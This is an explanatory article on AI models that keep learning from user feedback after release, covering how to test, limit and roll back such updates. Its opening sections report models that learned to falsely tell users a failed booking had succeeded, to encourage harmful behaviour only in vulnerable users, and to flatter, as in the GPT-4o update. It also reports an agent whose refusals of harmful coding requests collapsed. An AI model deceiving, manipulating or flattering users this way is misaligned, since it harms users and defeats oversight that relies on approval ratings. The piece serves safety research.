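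When a reward is based on people's reactions, a response can also earn approval by misleading the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before most of the test-time methods existed. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested.

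In one of these, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead. Kongsilp's airline customers also couldn't see what the agent had done, and they thanked it for changes it had never made.

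In another situation, users sought encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Most preferred sound advice, but a vulnerable minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else sound advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

To see why such a small group is enough, suppose vulnerable users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of sound ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%.

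| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Giving sound advice earns a model the highest ratings unless it can tell the groups apart. In that case, it gains another 1.2 points by harming the vulnerable users, and the other users' ratings don't discourage this. A company that watched only the average rating would see a small improvement. Standard tests would be little help either, because training often left scores for flattery and toxicity unchanged in the experiments of Williams and colleagues.

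The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training does when such rewards exist. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward these replies, or whether a current model would find the same tricks.

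### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when it shouldn't have. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

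The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The case is more informative about testing. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. A live comparison based on approval is a poor safeguard against flattery because users tend to approve of it.

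OpenAI trained, tested and released this version in the ordinary way, and the model did not learn while it answered users. If the model were updated continuously, there would be less time to notice a problem. A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor could with Composer, would have made about 19 updates in the four days between the start of the release and the start of the withdrawal. The scale was also far larger than in any experiment. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if 2% were vulnerable, that would have been ten million people.

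### How much do people reward flattery?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account with experiments on real people. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. Two versions were Llama models with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on preferences that these people and others had given two years earlier. Participants preferred both to the original model. The fine-tuned models were also more verbose, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Training on each person's own preferences gave little benefit beyond that of training on everyone's.

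Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants had, but they predicted individual choices badly, raised different topics and behaved differently over a conversation. This is a problem for ROSA, OpenClaw-RL and the manipulation experiments, which all depend on simulated users. Their average results may apply to real people better than their findings about how a conversation unfolds.

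However, people don't reward agreement in every setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on competing models, voters chose the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement by 23 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Of the three groups, those voters are probably the most like people who press a thumbs-up button.

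Even a weak preference for agreement could have a large effect if training pushed hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and the policy reaches the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty. It concludes that flattery comes from the preferences themselves, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove it. Under the optimum that He and colleagues used for majority voting, an extra reward of d for agreeing multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(d/β). With d = 0.05 and β = 0.04, the multiplier is about 3.5, which would raise a 25% rate of agreement to 54%.

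Real training has produced much smaller changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using another model as the judge. The judge's instructions emphasised one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage flattery, whereas 20 random values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. So a judge's instructions can increase flattery by accident, but this experiment gives no evidence that this happens quickly or with every instruction.

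A deployed model may also flatter users before it learns anything from them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery in several model families at successive stages of development. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, rather than from the later training on preferences. A developer therefore needs a measurement from before the updates to know whether learning from users made the flattery worse.

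### Similar failures without new weights

Past interactions can also cause trouble through the prompt, without changing a model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also added a one-paragraph user profile to the prompts of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven points on average, more than with their GRPO training. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and requests were synthetic, so the figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get flattery. But the test provides direct evidence from large commercial models, which the weight-training experiments lack.

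Agents that keep notes have similar problems. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback, while the underlying model stayed fixed. The assistants generally completed more tasks, but some applied a useful habit where it was unsafe, for example by disclosing access information that the recipient didn't need. The researchers revised the tasks until they found such failures, so their results show that recent models can fail this way but give little indication of how often they do in normal use.

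The largest drop in refusals without training came from a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Shao, Ren and colleagues found that it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% once its prompt included strategies distilled from its own earlier work.

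## How can lasting changes be limited, tested and undone?

Safety test results apply to the weights that the developer tested. If the model keeps learning, different weights may be in service by the time anyone reads the results. Cursor has released new versions of Composer up to once every five hours. At that pace, a week-long safety review would end with results for a model about 34 versions old. How much this matters depends partly on how long each update lasts and how many people it reaches.

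### Where to keep an update

| | Discard it after the question or conversation | Keep it in one user's adapter | Merge it into the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Nothing carries over | Slow, from one person's reactions | Faster, from everyone's reactions |
| Privacy | The weights retain nothing | Personal details may stay in a file that the operator can delete | Personal details may surface in a stranger's answers |
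| Errors | Affect one question or conversation | Affect one person repeatedly | Can affect everyone |
| Reversal | Automatic | Delete the adapter | Restore an earlier version of the model |

ROSA discards its updates when it resets, and AlphaProof discards the updates it makes when it trains a specialist copy for one theorem. The answer still comes from an altered model whose weights haven't been tested. But because every update starts from the same tested model, a developer can test the update procedure by running it on a sample of questions and checking whether the altered models still refuse harmful requests. With lasting updates, the starting model changes over time, so an earlier test of the procedure may no longer apply.

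*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) supports discarding some updates. Its models learned during use by predicting the next token of a text, without rewards. Keeping updates from text they had generated worsened their later predictions of real text, at sizes from 125 million to three billion parameters. A few runs produced most of the large failures, so an average over many users could hide them.

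Training a separate adapter for each user is a compromise that can slow learning, because one person supplies little feedback. OpenClaw-RL learned more slowly with separate models than with a shared one. Separate adapters also remove a partial safeguard, which is that a shared model has to recognise vulnerable users before harming them can increase its reward. An adapter trained only on a vulnerable user could learn the harmful behaviour without that step. Testing is also harder, since a service with a million adapters could test only a sample of them.

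Merged updates are hard to remove individually. Suppose an operator merges update A, trains update B on top of it, and then discovers that A was harmful. Subtracting A leaves the original model plus B, an untested combination, because B was trained with A in place. Going back to the version before A is safer, but it also discards B.

### Why new learning damages old abilities

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new, which happens because both rely on the same weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Some runs used GRPO with correct rewards and no KL penalty, and others imitated example solutions. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the benchmark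 scores nearly unchanged, while imitation lowered them.

The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

average over x of D(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

In a small image network, a curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

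The image task shows why reinforcement learning might forget less. The network had to classify digits as even or odd by answering with a digit, and any even answer was correct for an even digit. Suppose that for an image of an even digit it starts with 50% on "4", 20% on "8" and 30% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd answers and rescale the rest to 71% on "4" and 29% on "8". The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. Training the network to imitate a label that is always "8" gives a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. Both policies always answer correctly, but the first is much closer to the original.

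Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training finds the successful policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. They also constructed labels that kept this divergence as small as possible, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence, at least in the image network, that forgetting depends more on how far the policy moves than on which algorithm moves it.

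An operator can measure this distance without an answer key or any data from old tasks, which makes it useful at test time. However, a small distance does not show that the new answers are right. Under majority voting, for example, the closest policy that always gives the majority answer may always be wrong.

### Does the KL link hold up?

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) later found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit with that correlation would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some comparisons, the model with the larger divergence did not forget more.

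Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer sequences of tasks in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained image-reading models on five tasks in turn, from medical questions to navigation, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in per cent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method the paper proposes.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
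|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than imitation, but scores still fell 11 points with GRPO and 14 with GSPO. GSPO also lowered the model's average on outside benchmarks from 59.5 to 50.9. The KL penalty improved final accuracy here, but not consistently across the three model sizes, and it made new tasks harder to learn.

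Luo and colleagues attribute this to where the penalty measures the change. GRPO compares the two policies on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, a limit of 500 tokens and D = 0.0001, accuracy can fall by at most 16 points. At D = 0.004, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. So the formula identifies the right thing to measure, but it gives a useful guarantee only for very small changes.

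*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the same diagnosis. It found that forgetting over seven tasks closely followed changes in the model's internal activity on inputs from the tasks it had learned (rank correlation 0.85), rather than the model's general drift. Drift kept accumulating whether the model used one shared adapter or merged a new adapter after each task. An adapter makes a change easier to remove, but it doesn't stop successive changes from interfering with each other.

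After each task, CPO identifies the weights that changed most and penalizes further changes to them, which avoids storing old data. Penalizing changes to randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. But the method requires known boundaries between tasks, and a live service receives all kinds of requests at once.

### Sequences of test-time tasks

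Most experiments on test-time reinforcement learning could not have revealed this kind of forgetting, because they used one fixed set of tasks. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of TTRL and related methods.

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) provide an exception in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B without labels on mathematics, then general knowledge, then medicine, for 3,000 steps in total. Their method, ESRL, lost less of its earlier gains than TTRL and the other methods they compared. In ESRL, 16 copies of the model, each with small random changes, answer each question. ESRL uses their vote to train the main model and makes new copies from its latest version every ten questions. A vote among varied copies is meant to depend less on one policy's mistakes.

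ESRL still didn't prevent deterioration. During the mathematics stage, before any change of subject, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 45% and then fell to 27%. Larger batches made the curve smoother but limited learning, with a peak of only about 20% for batches of ten. Because accuracy fell before the subject changed, it is hard to separate forgetting caused by new tasks from damage caused by noisy votes. ESRL also has a KL penalty towards the original model, so its advantage may not come entirely from the altered copies.

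TTRL lowered accuracy partly by changing which answers the model tended to give. The model's chance of producing at least one right answer in 32 attempts stayed high, while its accuracy on a single attempt was much lower. Since the model could still produce right answers, more training might restore its single-attempt accuracy, but a user who asks once would notice the loss.

Other kinds of self-training show similar declines. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model wrote its own training material for each new passage it read, and its performance on earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines updates to a limited space so that the model file a developer ships never changes. After four successive updates, the model retained 31% of its initial recall on the first task. It also learned less each time, with initial recall falling from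 51% on the first task to 30% on the fourth.

### A cache of settled answers

Replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes old material into new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, such as sorting and adding digits. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks, while replay preserved it completely, even when the model had generated all the replayed data itself.

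PC-Dr.DPO, the method of Wang and colleagues that makes smaller updates when votes are weak, uses a selective form of replay. When all 32 responses to a question first agree, the system stores them in a cache. If the question returns and the vote favours a different answer, the system ignores the new vote and trains the model to reproduce the stored responses. For a cache C of responses to question x, it lowers

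L = −(1/|C|) · Σ log π(y | x), summed over the responses y in C

Unanimity is a strict condition. An answer with 90% probability wins all 32 votes only about 3% of the time, and one with 98% probability does so about half the time. The cache therefore mostly stores answers that the model already gives almost every time.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct finished at 58.4% on MATH-500 with the cache and 56.3% without it. Votes also became less accurate over time without the cache. The gain is encouraging but modest, since it amounts to about ten questions out of 500 for one model on one benchmark.

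Unanimous answers can be wrong. If the model's majority answer later changes from a wrong cached answer to the right one, the system trains the model to change back. The cache also has an effect only when the same question returns, which happens constantly in a fixed batch but much less often in a live service. It doesn't directly protect refusals or other abilities that the training questions don't cover.

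### Limits on the update and its inputs

A KL penalty is the easiest limit to add, but it does not reliably help. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained several models to predict the text of 5,000 synthetic news passages, with and without a fairly strong penalty. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on hard mathematics fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The seven-billion-parameter version's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. With an adapter, the larger model scored 43.5 but learned less of the news.

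Mathematics, programming and instruction following declined most. The models had largely acquired these abilities late in their original training, which is also when developers usually add refusals. Refusals may therefore be just as fragile, although this experiment did not measure them.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying the limit only to responses that a checker has confirmed as correct. Training could then still change the model's incorrect responses. But this method requires a reliable checker, which most conversations don't have.

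Filtering the training inputs has some experimental support. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated agents during long tasks and found that drift grew when an agent got stuck and trained repeatedly on similar text. Their method, which gives repeated phrases less weight, raised success by up to 5.0 points on simulated household tasks and 4.9 on software repairs, but used up to 1.9 times the resources of running without updates. The gains came mainly from preserving what the agents could already do.

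Harmful feedback is often harder for a program to detect than repetition. Khattar et al. and Williams et al. tried filters, but these stopped only some of the harm.

### Tests before each release

An operator can compare versions by running each one on the same fixed set of test prompts. Cursor's regression checks show that repeated testing is practical even with releases every few hours. But a test set can reveal only the problems it measures. OpenAI's release checks missed GPT-4o's flattery because they didn't measure it.

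Small changes are also hard to detect. Suppose a model normally complies with 1% of harmful requests, and an update doubles this to 2%. On a test of 1,000 harmful requests, the model would comply with about 10 before the update and 20 after it, on average. If the operator blocks any version that complies with at least 17, a harmless update has roughly a 3% chance of being blocked, and the harmful one has about a 22% chance of passing. With five harmless releases a day, the test would wrongly block one about once a week. A larger test set would reduce both errors but take longer to run.

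The operator should compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as the previous version. If each update raised harmful compliance by 0.1 points, no single step would look alarming, but 100 updates would add ten points. At one release every five hours, this would take about three weeks. The operator also has to keep the test prompts out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the test while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

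A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. This limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it won't reveal a problem such as flattery if the operator measures only approval. Staging also takes time, during which feedback on the older version becomes less useful for training. How best to balance these drawbacks is an open question, and published results don't show how well staging works for a model that learns continuously.

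### Getting back to an earlier version

An operator who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly, and storing these copies is affordable. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing a release every five hours for a year would take roughly 245 terabytes. Adapters would need far less.

Deciding when to restore an earlier version is harder. An automatic system could restore the last approved version whenever a test score crossed a limit, which could be faster than the few days OpenAI needed with GPT-4o. There still seems to be no published trial of this for language models that learn from their users. It would also depend on the right measurements, since the warning signs of collapse that can be measured without an answer key can look normal while a model settles on wrong answers.

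The feedback that caused a problem can remain in the training buffer after the operator restores the weights, and the next update may then repeat the mistake. Restoring the weights also leaves earlier errors in place, such as a false booking confirmation or faulty code in a customer's project. A record of which model version wrote each response would at least help the operator find the people affected.

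### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take measures to address any such feedback loops. A hiring system that learned from decisions it had influenced would be a clear example.

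Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exception covers changes to the system and its performance, so a general statement that the model will learn from users would probably not be enough. An open-ended reward makes the changes hard to describe, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will learn.

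These provisions have little practical force yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the obligations of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant would usually fall outside both categories.

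In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In its December 2024 guidance on AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, but the manufacturer has to set the criteria that an update must meet before it goes into use.

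Such a plan could suit a scan-reading program that retrains on confirmed diagnoses and must keep its error rate below a stated limit. A plan would be much harder to write for a medical chatbot that learns from patients' thanks, because a patient may thank it for advice that later proves wrong.
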